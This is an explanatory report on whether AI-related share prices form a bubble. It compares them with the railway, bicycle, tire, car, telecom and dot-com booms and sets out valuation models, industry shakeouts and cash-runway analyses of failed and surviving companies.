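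AI meets most of their conditions. Investors disagree about whether application firms, model developers or infrastructure firms will keep the profits. Anyone can try a chatbot, as investors in the online toy shop eToys could buy toys there. In February 2000, eToys was worth 35% more than the Toys "R" Us chain, which took in as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. Pure plays in AI were scarcer until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, because Microsoft and Alphabet have large older businesses and the leading model developers were private.

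The evidence on inexperienced investors is weaker. In the newsletter econjared, the economist Jared Bernstein doubts that small investors trade enough AI shares, compared with institutions, to push prices far from their value for long. He suggests herding as another explanation, in which investors buy because they see others buying and assume that they know something. But professionals can also be inexperienced. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

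The press index that put the chance of an AI bubble at 97% is, in effect, an attempt to measure the story around AI. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the index draws on about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. It stood at 94% before the dot-com crash. The researchers found that journalists constantly warn of bubbles that never burst, so the index depends on warnings becoming much more intense than usual.

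### How uncertainty can justify high prices

A high price can be fair even if the company will probably disappoint. If a company's earnings are certain to grow by 20% a year, they will be 6.2 times as large after ten years. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 40% a year throughout, the average growth rate is still 20%, but earnings will either stay the same or become 29 times as large, an average of 15 times. Uncertainty more than doubles the expected earnings because, with compounding, faster growth adds far more to earnings than slower growth takes away.

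If investors set the price in proportion to expected earnings and then learn that growth will be 0%, the price falls by 93%. The original price was still fair, given the uncertainty about growth.

Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, use this idea to question whether technology shares were overpriced even in March 2000, just before the Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value. They begin with a standard formula for valuing a share:

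price ÷ next year's dividend = 1 ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the yearly growth of dividends. If r is 20% and g is certain to be 18%, the share is worth 50 times its dividend. If g is instead equally likely to be any rate between about 6% and 20%, the share is worth the same amount, even though g averages only 13%. If investors were certain of 13%, they would pay only about 14 times the dividend.

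In this example, the top tenth of the possible growth rates accounts for about two thirds of the share's value. At the very top of the range, growth almost equals the return that investors demand, so the formula gives a value of more than 7,000 times the dividend, even though no company can grow that fast forever.

Pastor and Veronesi therefore use the formula only as an illustration. In their full model, competition eventually wipes out a company's unusually high profits. They treat the Nasdaq as one large company and assume that competition will arrive after 20 years on average. They also assume that investors demand 3% a year more from shares in general than from safe assets, and expect Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value (assets minus debts, as recorded in their accounts) than companies on the older exchanges. The model then gives these results:

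| Uncertainty about average profitability (standard deviation) | Price ÷ book value | Yearly volatility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 25% |
| 3% | 7.41 | 40% |
| 3.38% | 8.55 | 47% |
| Actual Nasdaq, March 2000 | 8.55 | 41% to 47% |

The model explains little more than half of the Nasdaq's actual price without uncertainty, but matches it exactly when the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3.38%. Because the model could fit almost any price by assuming enough uncertainty, Pastor and Veronesi check it against volatility. Greater uncertainty should make prices more volatile, since each piece of news changes investors' expectations more. The same level of uncertainty also roughly explains the Nasdaq's actual volatility.

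The assumptions about profits are optimistic but not impossible. The median forecast is that Nasdaq companies would earn about 15% a year on their book value over the next twenty years. Pharmaceutical companies that existed in 1954 earned about 25% a year for 45 years, though Pastor and Veronesi admit that one industry can sustain such returns more easily than a whole index. If competition arrives after 15 years instead of 20, the assumed advantage has to rise from 3 percentage points to 5.

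The model also fits most of the twelve companies tested, including Microsoft, Intel and Dell. It fits Amazon and Priceline worst, because both were losing so much money that only an implausible degree of uncertainty could justify their prices. Yet Amazon became one of the biggest winners in stock market history, so a company can turn out to be worth far more than a price that once looked impossible to justify.

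Pastor and Veronesi argue that a steep rise and a crash don't prove investors in the late 1990s were irrational, though they don't claim those investors were fully rational.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

Uncertainty about which company will win can't raise the fair value of an industry. If a market will certainly be worth $100 billion, the ten companies competing for it are worth $100 billion together, however hard it is to guess the winner. Their total value can be higher if the size of the market is also uncertain. If the industry could grow by 0% or 40%, investors should pay for the average outcome, which is far above the outcome with 20% growth. Investors can therefore reasonably price one company as a possible failure or a possible next Microsoft, but they can't price every company in a group that way unless there is room for several Microsofts.

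The kind of news that causes a crash therefore helps show whether prices were fair. If they were, an industry would crash only when bad news affected most of its companies at once, such as evidence that customers won't pay, because bad news about one company would mostly be good news for its rivals. In disk drives, sales beat the forecasts, but investors had underestimated how many competitors there were, which they could have checked beforehand. That favors Stevenson and Sahlman's explanation over honest uncertainty.

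High prices with calm trading would be evidence against the uncertainty explanation, but volatile prices don't confirm it, because investor excitement also causes large price swings. The Nasdaq's sharp swings in 2000 could have come from either uncertainty or excitement.

Researchers can also look at many booms together. If investors usually pay fair prices for uncertain prospects, people who buy after a steep rise should do about as well as the market on average, with some large gains making up for the crashes. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found roughly this in American industries. The investor Jeremy Grantham (2026) is much gloomier in *Valuing AI*. His firm, GMO, studied more than 300 cases in which prices had risen two standard deviations above their long-term trend, and in large developed stock markets they had always fallen back to it. GMO measured how far whole asset classes stood above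 a trend, while Greenwood, Shleifer and You followed industries after a fast rise. Grantham's result also depends on how he draws the trend line. If the line uses prices from after a peak, a later crash pulls it down and makes the peak look more extreme than it did at the time.

Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest looking at who is buying as another test. They argue that a theory of rational investors can't explain why bubbles are more likely when many novices enter the market. The objection is fair, but novices may also arrive because prices are already rising.

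If uncertainty explains the high price of AI-related shares, that price should fall relative to earnings as people learn how much AI is worth to the economy, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). Either prices could fall or earnings could grow faster than prices. Investors in American technology companies now pay less for each dollar of expected profit than they did at the start of 2024. But this ratio would also fall if a building boom had temporarily raised profits, so it can't yet be used to distinguish lasting earnings growth from an earnings bubble.

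### Adding up the AI industry

The most direct test for AI is to calculate how much money the whole industry must make to justify its price, then compare that with a forecast for the whole market. Stevenson and Sahlman applied this test to disk drives, and Goldman Sachs used a version of it when it compared the rise in AI-related companies' value with what AI might earn.

We can turn the bank's figures into yearly revenue by assuming that a mature AI company is worth 25 times its profit and keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit:

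| Value to justify | Yearly profit required | Yearly revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| $27 trillion (rise in value, all AI-related companies) | $1.08 trillion | $4.3 trillion |
| $14 trillion (rise in value, companies most purely devoted to AI) | $0.56 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| $9 trillion (Goldman's baseline for what AI is worth) | $0.36 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

These amounts come on top of what the companies would have earned without AI, and they grow if investors have to wait. An investor who requires an 8% annual return and receives no dividends needs $27 trillion to become almost $40 trillion in five years. By then, the companies would need about $1.6 trillion in annual profit and about $6.3 trillion in annual revenue. Different assumptions change these figures greatly. For example, if the companies keep half of their revenue as profit, they need only half as much revenue.

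Investors can test for overpricing by checking whether the market shares implied by each company's price add up to more than the whole market. This is harder for AI than it was for disk drives. The drive makers sold similar products to the same customers, so when one company gained sales, another often lost them. In AI, a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer can all succeed together. The check is most reliable among direct rivals, such as the model developers.

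Several companies can also report the same customer spending as revenue. If a law firm pays an application firm $100, the application firm pays a model developer $40, and the developer pays a cloud company $20, the three companies together report $160 in revenue, although the customer spent only $100. An analyst who compares that $160 with a forecast of customer spending will overestimate how close the industry is to its target. Shareholdings cause a similar problem. Part of Amazon's value comes from its stake in Anthropic, so adding the full values of both companies counts the stake twice and overstates the industry's total value.

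Pastor and Veronesi's argument applies here as well. Investors should compare prices with the average of all possible outcomes, and a baseline forecast may be well below that average. If there is an 80% chance that AI is worth Goldman's $9 trillion and a 20% chance that it is worth $99 trillion, the average is $27 trillion, and the whole rise in value is fair. The disagreement is then about whether a 20% chance of $99 trillion is reasonable. If it is, AI shares could be fairly priced and still have an 80% chance of losing most of their gains.

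Few economists claim to know whether AI is a bubble. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman says it probably is, but he is less confident than he was about housing twenty years ago because the technology is so new that past patterns may not apply. Bernstein also calls it "probably a bubble" in a conversation published as Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), but expects AI to raise productivity significantly.

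The best evidence against a bubble is the growth of AI companies' sales. The payments firm Stripe reports that AI companies are increasing their revenue faster than any earlier generation it has seen, which has weakened the journalist Derek Thompson's belief in a bubble. He notes that in many earlier booms, companies built too much and revenue came too late. Fast sales growth does make a lack of demand less likely. But disk-drive sales grew 48-fold in five years and beat every forecast, and the shares still lost almost three quarters of their value because the industry's profits could not support so many companies.

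## Which companies survived the booms in railways, cars, computers and telecoms?

Most of the companies that joined these booms disappeared, often while their industry was still growing. Manufacturers and network builders disappeared in different ways. A carmaker that can't match its rivals' costs usually closes or sells out to one of them. When a railway or telephone company goes bankrupt, its network is already built, so a new owner can buy it cheaply and keep it running, though the original investors lose their money.

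### Why most manufacturers disappear

In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper identified every American company that made cars, tires or televisions, and the years it entered and left the industry. Day and Fein give figures for personal computers in *Shakeouts in Digital Markets*.

| Industry | Most producers at one time | Later number | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had over 80% of the market in 1930 |
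| Tires | 278 | 43 | Four companies had over 70% in 1930 |
| Televisions | 105 | 21 | RCA, Zenith and General Electric |
| Personal computers | 832 | 8 to 10 viable companies | |

The number of personal-computer makers fell over about fifteen years. In the first half of the twentieth century, according to Day and Fein, a shakeout typically began 20 to 30 years after the first company entered the market and lasted more than ten years.

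Weak demand doesn't explain these falls. Buenstorf and Klepper report in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* that American tire production grew strongly until 1929, yet the number of producers dropped from 278 in 1922 to 122 in 1929.

Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, traces shakeouts to an advantage of size. Finding a cheaper way to make a tire costs about the same whether a company makes two million tires a year or twenty million, but the larger company saves ten times as much. In a later version of the model, a company's profit each year is:

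profit = (price − shared cost + saving from its own research) × output − research spending − cost of growing

Every company can copy last year's improvements for free, so they all have the same basic cost per tire, and only this year's improvement gives a company an edge. Growing fast is expensive because a company has to find customers and absorb new workers and machines, so a newcomer can't simply start out as large as the established companies.

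Suppose tires sell for $10.00, every company can make them for $9.96, and $1 million of research cuts a company's cost by 10 cents a tire. Leaving aside the cost of growing, a company that makes 20 million tires earns $0.8 million without the research and $1.8 million with it. A company that makes 2 million tires earns $80,000 without the research and would lose $720,000 with it, so it does no research. A year later, every company has copied the improvement and can make tires for $9.86. But the large company has expanded, and the extra tires have pushed the price down to $9.85, so the small company now loses a cent on every tire. The large company earns $0.8 million if it still makes about 20 million tires and spends another $1 million on research to save another 10 cents a tire.

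Early in an industry's life, product prices are high enough for newcomers to make money. As established companies expand, prices fall until even the most capable newcomer would lose money, and entry stops. Profit margins keep shrinking, and the latest and least capable entrants leave first. A shakeout can therefore happen even if no company makes a mistake and everyone can copy the leaders.

Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, instead trace the tire shakeout to a single invention, the Banbury mixer, which a supplier patented in 1916 for mixing rubber with chemicals. In their theory, a major invention increases the best size for a company. The companies that master it expand and drive down the price, and many of the others leave the industry.

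Buenstorf and Klepper used about 12,600 American tire patents to test whether mastering the Banbury mixer decided which companies survived. If it had, tire makers should have patented many improvements related to the mixer, but they patented very few. Banbury himself was the inventor on 15 of the 17 patents that mention his name. The mixer's manufacturer also helped buyers adapt it to their factories, so owning one gave a tire company little advantage over its rivals.

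The cord tire was much harder to master. Its parallel threads rubbed against each other less than those of a woven fabric, so it lasted longer, but it required special machinery. Cord tires rose from 10% of sales in 1917 to nearly all sales by 1925. Among 162 companies that made tires in 1920, those that made cord tires left the industry at a 52% lower yearly rate than those that didn't. The largest cord makers also left at a 43% lower rate than the smallest, while size made little difference among companies that made only the older fabric tires.

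Size therefore seems to have protected tire makers only if they also adopted the better product. The cord tire may have helped companies survive less than these figures suggest, because well-run companies may have adopted it sooner and lasted longer for other reasons. The cord tire also encouraged many new companies to enter the industry at a bad time. Between 1917 and 1922, 249 companies started making tires, and more than 56% of them lasted less than five years.

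Some industries went decades without a shakeout. The number of American laser makers rose for 35 years. Customers needed different lasers for different purposes, so a company that found a cheaper way to make one kind gained little advantage in the others. Then a new type of laser began to replace several older ones, and the number of makers fell by half within ten years.

### How much early entry and experience helped

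Klepper's lists show how much an early start improved a company's chances of becoming one of the leaders:

| Industry | Year of entry | Companies that entered | Companies that became leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires | 1901–1911 | 105 | 11 (10%) |
| Tires | 1912–1925 | 406 | 5 (1%) |
| Televisions | 1946–1948 | 72 | 7 (10%) |
| Televisions | 1949–1957 | 84 | 1 (1%) |

Early entrants were about eight times as likely as late ones to become leaders, but nine out of ten never did.

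Tire makers that entered before 1917 also lasted longer, surviving 13 years on average, compared with seven for those that entered between 1917 and 1922. Part of the difference comes from timing, because early entrants had several fairly safe years before the shakeout began. Only about 8% of companies left the industry each year before 1922, but about 20% left each year from 1922 to 1930.

Many early leaders had experience in a related business. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, found that radio makers came to dominate the American television industry. Of the 265 radio makers that existed when the television industry began, the larger and more experienced ones, especially those that made radios for the home, were more likely to start making televisions and lasted longer.

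Among carmakers, established companies from other industries generally outlasted start-ups, but start-ups whose founders had worked for a leading carmaker did best. Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* attributes Detroit's dominance to four successful early companies in the area and the many successful firms that grew out of them.

These spinoffs also had more money, so experience may not account for all of their success. About 54% of Detroit spinoffs started with more than $50,000, compared with 19% of other start-ups outside Detroit. *Scaling Production*, a reexamination of Detroit's rise, objects that Klepper relies mainly on how long companies survived and leaves out how many cars they made. Judged by survival, a company that built a few hundred cars over twenty years did as well as one that built a million.

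Related experience gave companies a less lasting advantage in semiconductors. General Electric, RCA and other established electronics companies led the industry at first, but newer firms such as Intel and AMD later replaced them. Klepper found that spinoffs were especially common among the later leaders in Silicon Valley.

Day and Fein argue that the value of an early start depends on the kind of market. When a technology creates a new market, as television did, the survivors have usually been the companies with the largest market shares before the shakeout. When it only improves an existing market, established companies have the advantage because they already have the customers and skills they need. More than 800 biotechnology companies started between 1979 and 1989, but few survived on their own, because they lacked the drug companies' sales forces and knowledge of regulation.

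Personal computers fit this rule less well. Commodore was one of the best-selling brands of the early 1980s but went out of business in 1994, and IBM sold its personal-computer business to China's Lenovo in 2005. Dell, which started only in 1984, survived.

### The British bicycle boom

Shareholders in Britain's bicycle makers gained little even when the companies survived. Air-filled tires had made cycling much more comfortable, and demand for bicycles rose rapidly in 1895. Nearly 700 cycle companies sold shares to the public between 1895 and 1897 (Quinn and Turner, 2020, *Wheeler-Dealers*).

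Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, collected the daily share prices of 143 makers of bicycles, tires and tubes from old newspapers. His index more than tripled between January and May 1896, then lost 76% of its value by the end of 1898. The average dividend fell from 18% of the shares' face value in May 1896 to 1.4% in 1899.

By 1910, 113 of the 134 companies whose fate Quinn could trace no longer existed in their original form. Bankruptcy was the most common reason. Some companies instead merged at the height of the boom and made their shareholders a large profit.

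The other 21 companies were still operating after 1910, but their share prices averaged 42% of face value in December 1903. Even an investor who had picked only these survivors and paid face value would have been down 58% by then, before dividends.

Demand for bicycles had fallen as cycling went out of fashion, and British companies faced American competition but were unwilling to offer cheaper models. The surviving companies didn't recover until after 1906, when they began to cut prices. Most of the companies that succeeded in the long term moved into related products. Dunlop made tires for other vehicles, Triumph made motorcycles, and Rover made cars. The main exception was Raleigh, which became a global success in bicycles only after a private buyer took it over in 1908, when it was in serious financial trouble.

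One warning sign came in June 1896, when the financial paper *Money* noted that most owners who sold their bicycle businesses to new public companies took cash rather than shares. *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?* (Quinn and Turner, 2025) found that directors and employees of cycle companies sold much of their stock during the crash. Many of those left holding shares were gentlemen who lived near a stock exchange and had the time and money to speculate, not the inexperienced investors people usually imagine as a bubble's victims.

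### The British railway mania

A railway company must spend most of its money before the first passenger pays, so it depends on forecasts of traffic. In the 1840s, British railways raised nearly all of that money from private individuals, many of them new to investing in shares. Buyers typically paid a small deposit and owed the rest when the company asked for it, so they had to keep paying even as share prices fell.

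Britain had 2,240 miles of railway in service in 1844. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorized 805 miles of new line that year, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national budget of about £50 million.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have known from reliable figures that there wouldn't be enough traffic. In 1844 an average mile of railway had cost £35,700 to build and brought in £3,280 a year. If running costs took 40% of that revenue, the owners earned about 5.5% on their money. If a rival line then took half the traffic and running costs fell in proportion, they would earn only 2.8%.

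An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Companies kept building, and in 1850 they still spent more than in any year before 1845. If a company has spent £8 million on a line that needs another £2 million to finish and will then earn £150,000 a year, the return on the whole project is only 1.5%. But the return on the last £2 million is 7.5%, so it makes sense to finish. A crash can therefore leave an industry with even more capacity than it had when prices peaked.

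The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. The shares, which had a face value of £50, rose to £120 and fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Charles Darwin did better with the larger London and North Western, whose shares were down about 55% from their peak. Trains kept running on both lines. The York company merged with its neighbors in 1854 to form the North Eastern Railway.

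Brontë's railway had paid a 10% dividend for some years, but dividends were a poor sign of strength. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) reports that George Hudson, who controlled the line and several others, paid existing shareholders out of newly raised capital. Hudson also had his companies buy shares from him at inflated prices.

Railway shares recovered somewhat after 1849, but even in 1855 *The Economist* described the railways as an honor to the country but "great failures" commercially. Passengers gained far more than shareholders did. Harford reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that suggests this outcome is common. Between 1948 and 2001, American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to consumers.

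Britain could have built its railways for less. The economic historian William Quinn told Harford that building them through a bubble, rather than planning them centrally as much of Europe did, left the country with an inefficient network that still causes problems. But Quinn found that the crash did limited damage to the rest of the economy, because banks had mostly stayed out of financing the railways.

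The railway mania of the 1830s ended very differently from that of the 1840s. Investors put in about half as much money, and prices collapsed in 1837. But Odlyzko (2010) found in *This time is different* that the new lines then succeeded and that investors who held on made a profit. This was probably in part because the first lines could connect large cities without sharing the traffic. The lines' success also misled investors in the 1840s, who had seen railways recover from one crash and expected high profits again.

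### The American telecom boom

American telecom companies borrowed much more heavily than the railways had. A 1996 law opened local telephone service to competition just as fiber-optic and wireless technology was improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom that began in 1997 to these two changes, which made demand very hard to forecast. Telecom companies' share of new American high-yield bonds, which risky borrowers issue, rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half in 2000. Many of the borrowers had business plans but few customers.

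The most influential forecasts of internet traffic were far too high. Executives at WorldCom's internet subsidiary said for years that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean about 300,000-fold growth in five years. Doubling once a year, which is closer to what happened, would mean 32-fold growth over the same period.

The bust began in 2000. Telecom companies around the world had built up more than $1 trillion in debt, their shares lost about $4 trillion in value, and their capital spending fell by half, according to Noam (2006). Global Crossing, which had laid fiber around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after a huge accounting fraud.

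The satellite phone company Iridium sold for even less. According to the Australian consultancy Caslon, investors had put about $6 billion into it before it went bankrupt in August 1999, less than a year after its launch, and new owners bought it for $25 million. To earn 10% a year, the new owners needed an annual profit of only $2.5 million, compared with $600 million for the original investors.

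A buyer with such low costs can charge prices that would ruin a company still paying for its own network at the original price. One company's bankruptcy can therefore weaken rivals that stayed solvent. But some companies failed again after bankruptcy, because cutting their debt didn't bring them customers. McLeodUSA, once valued by the market at more than $5 billion, went through bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005.

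The older local telephone companies bought some of the largest networks. SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom in 2006. Both buyers had a lot of debt, but they had millions of customers who paid a phone bill every month.

Demand took years to catch up with the networks, but *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025), a follow-up to the study by Couper and colleagues, concludes that the investment "did not go to waste." Noam found that the industry stabilized in 2004, but Global Crossing was still losing money in 2010, eight years after its bankruptcy. One reason is that engineers kept finding ways to send more data through the same fiber, so capacity grew even without new cables.

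O'Trakoun also compares the first ten quarters after ChatGPT's release with the ten quarters from the start of 1995. American investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 23% after inflation in the recent period, compared with 37% for communications equipment in the earlier one. Data center construction nearly tripled in the recent period, while construction of communications facilities grew by only 8% in the earlier one and didn't surge until 1999. The equipment figures are only roughly comparable, because the recent category includes much that has little to do with AI and was already worth $1.2 trillion a year when ChatGPT appeared.

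### The suppliers that lent to their customers

Many new telecom companies also borrowed from the companies that made their equipment. By 2000, the American manufacturer Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, and its Canadian rival Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion. Cisco, which made internet equipment, lent to customers too.

Vendor financing made sales look safer than they were. Suppose a supplier lends a telephone company $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make. The supplier can report $100 million in revenue and a $40 million profit, although the only cash it has received is the money it lent. If the customer fails and repays nothing, the supplier loses the $60 million it spent and writes off the profit as well. It may also have to compete with its own nearly new equipment when the customer's creditors sell it.

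Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings to telephone networks by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and another company bought most of its assets for $42.5 million. Lucent lost $16.2 billion in its 2001 financial year, partly because of bad loans and partly because orders fell across the industry. In 2006 it merged with the French company Alcatel.

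Nortel lasted until 2009, when it went bankrupt after years of shrinking sales and an accounting scandal. Its shares became worthless, but a group including Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for its patents in 2011. Even an equipment maker with valuable technology, a leading market share and far more experience than its customers could still depend on their ability to pay.

### Which traits predict survival

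Survivors are much easier to study than companies that disappeared, which can make survivors' traits look more important than they were. Of the 16 leading tire makers on Klepper's list, 11 entered by 1911, but so did 94 companies that never became leaders. Studying only the leaders could therefore exaggerate the benefit of starting early. To avoid this mistake, Klepper searched old trade directories for every producer, and Quinn used official records of companies that had closed. Both methods can still miss companies that failed before anyone listed them.

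Klepper describes cars, tires, televisions and penicillin as extreme cases of shakeouts, so we can't use them to estimate how many companies usually disappear.

The evidence that early entry and related experience help companies survive is strongest in manufacturing, where researchers could compare survivors with the companies that left. But an early start can be a disadvantage if a company has to build everything before it knows whether customers will come. Iridium offered the first worldwide satellite phone service, but the people who bought its satellites for $25 million did much better by arriving later.

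In Klepper's theory, a large manufacturer survives because it spreads the cost of research over many products it already sells. A telecom company with a huge but nearly empty network lacked this advantage because it had to spread its interest payments over very few customers. WorldCom and Global Crossing were among the largest companies in their industry and still went bankrupt.

The evidence that low debt helped companies survive comes mostly from telecoms, because the manufacturing studies didn't measure debt. Heavy borrowing made it harder to wait for demand, but it didn't always lead to bankruptcy. The fiber company Level 3 had billions of dollars of debt when the market crashed. In July 2002, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and two other investors put $500 million into Level 3, which later bought several weakened rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011. Level 3 never went bankrupt,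 but investors who bought its shares at their 2000 peak lost more than 90% of their money.

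## Who survived the dot-com crash, and could it have been foreseen?

Companies that sold over the internet crashed at the same time as the telecom companies that built its networks. About half of a broad sample of internet start-ups were still in business in 2004, far more than most people remember. Investors could have predicted some of the failures, mainly by checking how quickly each company was using up its cash. But this check also wrongly flagged companies that survived, most famously Amazon, and missed several of the largest bankruptcies.

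### How many companies survived

Researchers who followed dot-com companies found that fewer failed than most people guess, although their results seem to conflict. The usual guess is about 90%, according to *Lessons of the Last Bubble* in strategy+business.

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) draws on 1,142 proposals that a single venture capital fund received between 1998 and 2002. Its sample is the 788 internet companies from that pool that had built a website and offered something for sale. In 2004, 48% of them were still operating. Only 14% ever raised venture capital, so the sample includes many small companies that newspapers ignored.

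Cockburn and Wagner (2007), in *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs*, followed 356 internet and software companies that listed on NASDAQ between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 63% had left the exchange.

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate acquisitions from failures:

| | Start-ups that sought venture funding | Companies listed on NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 788 | 356 |
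| Still independent | 41% | 37% |
| Bought by or merged with another company | 7% | 38% |
| Closed, or removed from the exchange for business failure | 52% | 25% |

Goldfarb and colleagues count a company as a survivor if either the company or its buyer still offered the service. Cockburn and Wagner measure how long a company's shares kept trading, so a merger ends that period just as a bankruptcy does. If we count mergers as survival in both samples, 48% of the start-ups in the first study and 75% of the listed companies in the second survived. The listed companies therefore seem to have done better, though the headline figures suggest the opposite. They also had far more money, raising an average of $143 million each when they went public, while 59% of the start-ups reported no outside investment.

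The 75% is probably somewhat too high, because some buyers shut down the products they had bought. But NASDAQ also removed companies whose shares stayed below $1, and some of those kept operating. The 48% survival rate excludes another 205 internet companies in the fund's files that never launched a product. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 38%.

An acquisition can be a success or a rescue. Cockburn and Wagner found that companies that merged had fairly stable sales and improving operating results in the quarters beforehand, while those that failed had falling sales and were rapidly running out of cash. That suggests many mergers weren't rescues. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to find out how the 57 acquired companies in their sample had fared, but gave up because every announcement described the deal in positive terms.

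Internet companies didn't fail unusually often for a new industry. About 14% of the start-ups closed in an average year, compared with 15% of carmakers in the first decade of the twentieth century and 21% during that industry's shakeout of 1910 and 1911. Online marketplaces where businesses trade with each other did slightly better. Of nearly 2,000 that opened during the boom, 55% were still active two years after the Nasdaq reached its low in September 2002, strategy+business reports.

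The failures also came in a fairly short burst. The research firm Webmergers counted 345 dot-com closures and bankruptcies in the first half of 2001 and 93 in the first half of 2002, according to Datamation (2002). It had counted 835 since the start of 2000, but we can't calculate a failure rate from that total without knowing how many companies there were.

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the boom produced too few internet companies. Investors believed in a strategy called "Get Big Fast", in which a company spent heavily to win a market before its rivals could. They therefore put large sums into a few companies, and founders with smaller plans may have stayed away. The reverse happened in disk drives, where dozens of well-funded rivals crowded into one market. But the only direct evidence for the theory is the high survival rate, and websites may instead have survived because they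 cost little to keep running.

Survival did little for the investors who had funded that strategy. Of the 138 start-ups Goldfarb and colleagues studied that had raised at least $3 million each, 69 had closed by 2004, 17 had been sold or had listed their shares, and 52 were still private. Investors lost 44.5% a year on the 86 companies with a known outcome. If each of the other 52 had later paid out as much as the average of the 17 that were sold or listed, the whole group would have returned 11% a year, a scenario they consider optimistic.

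Investors who started earlier did much better. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study by Hendershott of more than 435 venture-backed dot-coms, in which a dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies that raised the money between 1995 and 1997.

### How long the cash would last

The simplest way to look for companies in danger was to estimate their runway:

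runway = cash ÷ cash lost per quarter

A company with $60 million that loses $20 million a quarter has a runway of three quarters. If it cuts its losses to $10 million a quarter, the money lasts six quarters. If it instead raises another $40 million, the money lasts five.

On March 20, 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq peaked, the financial magazine *Barron's* published estimates of when 207 listed internet companies would run out of cash. Pegasus Research International made the estimates by assuming that each company would keep earning and spending at its rate from the last quarter of 1999. It found that 51 of the companies, about a quarter, would run out within a year (Willoughby, 2000, *Burning Up*).

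Pegasus ranked the companies by how soon their cash would run out. Some of its warnings were good, but several companies near the safe end of the list also failed:

| Company | Business | Rank out of 207 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Network Services | Information security | 1 | Closed in April 2001 |
| CDNow | Music retailer | 2 | Bertelsmann bought it in 2000 |
| Peapod | Online grocer | 4 | Ahold bought control in 2000 |
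| Amazon | Online retailer | 45 | Survived |
| eToys | Toy retailer | 49 | Bankrupt in March 2001 |
| Webvan | Online grocer | 165 | Bankrupt in July 2001 |
| Exodus | Data centers | 181 | Bankrupt in September 2001 |
| PSINet | Internet access | 204 | Bankrupt in mid-2001 |

There seems to be no published count of how many of the 51 failed. At least twelve had gone bankrupt or closed by the end of 2002: Pilot, eToys, drkoop.com, Egghead.com, MotherNature.com, CyberCash, AppliedTheory, Beyond.com, PlanetRx, NorthPoint, PurchasePro and Interliant. At least seven of these failed after the predicted year. Many of the others found a buyer, and some, such as Amazon and the online magazine *Salon*, stayed independent for years.

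Twelve out of 51 is 24%, about the same as the 25% of Cockburn and Wagner's companies that left NASDAQ because their business failed. By this rough comparison, the companies on the list weren't clearly more likely to fail than other listed internet companies. But the list may have predicted failure better than it appears, because twelve is a minimum and a company could lose its listing without going bankrupt.

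Many of the false alarms came from old data. Pegasus used accounts from the end of December, so it missed the money that companies had raised since then. The business marketplace VerticalNet ranked fifth even though Microsoft had agreed to invest $100 million in it. VerticalNet, CDNow and the security firm Secure Computing were among the companies that publicly disputed the figures, according to The Register (2000). The last quarter of the year can also be unrepresentative for seasonal businesses.

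Companies also changed their behavior as money became harder to find. In *Up In Smoke* (2000), a follow-up three months later, Willoughby reported that the industry had burned $1.15 billion in the first quarter of 2000, 24% less than in the previous quarter. The Pegasus ranking was useful only if investors kept updating it, because a company's position could change greatly in three months. Amazon moved from 45th to 147th, while the lender Mortgage.com moved from 136th to 18th and failed before the end of the year.

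A long cash runway was misleading when a company planned to spend much faster than before. Webvan had taken in only $395,000 in the first half of 1999 and lost $35.1 million, but it signed a $1 billion contract for 26 highly automated warehouses. It eventually built three, which ran at only 30% to 40% of capacity, strategy+business reports. Pegasus's method assumed that Webvan's spending would stay the same, so it left out the cost of the expansion.

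Another error was to overlook debt. Willoughby reported in June that Exodus had begun to generate cash, and Pegasus's president, Greg Kyle, named it as a company worth buying. But the measure of cash flow was earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It left out interest payments and the cost of new data centers, which Exodus was struggling to pay for. Exodus and PSINet both owed billions of dollars when they failed, like the telecom companies that went bankrupt around the same time.

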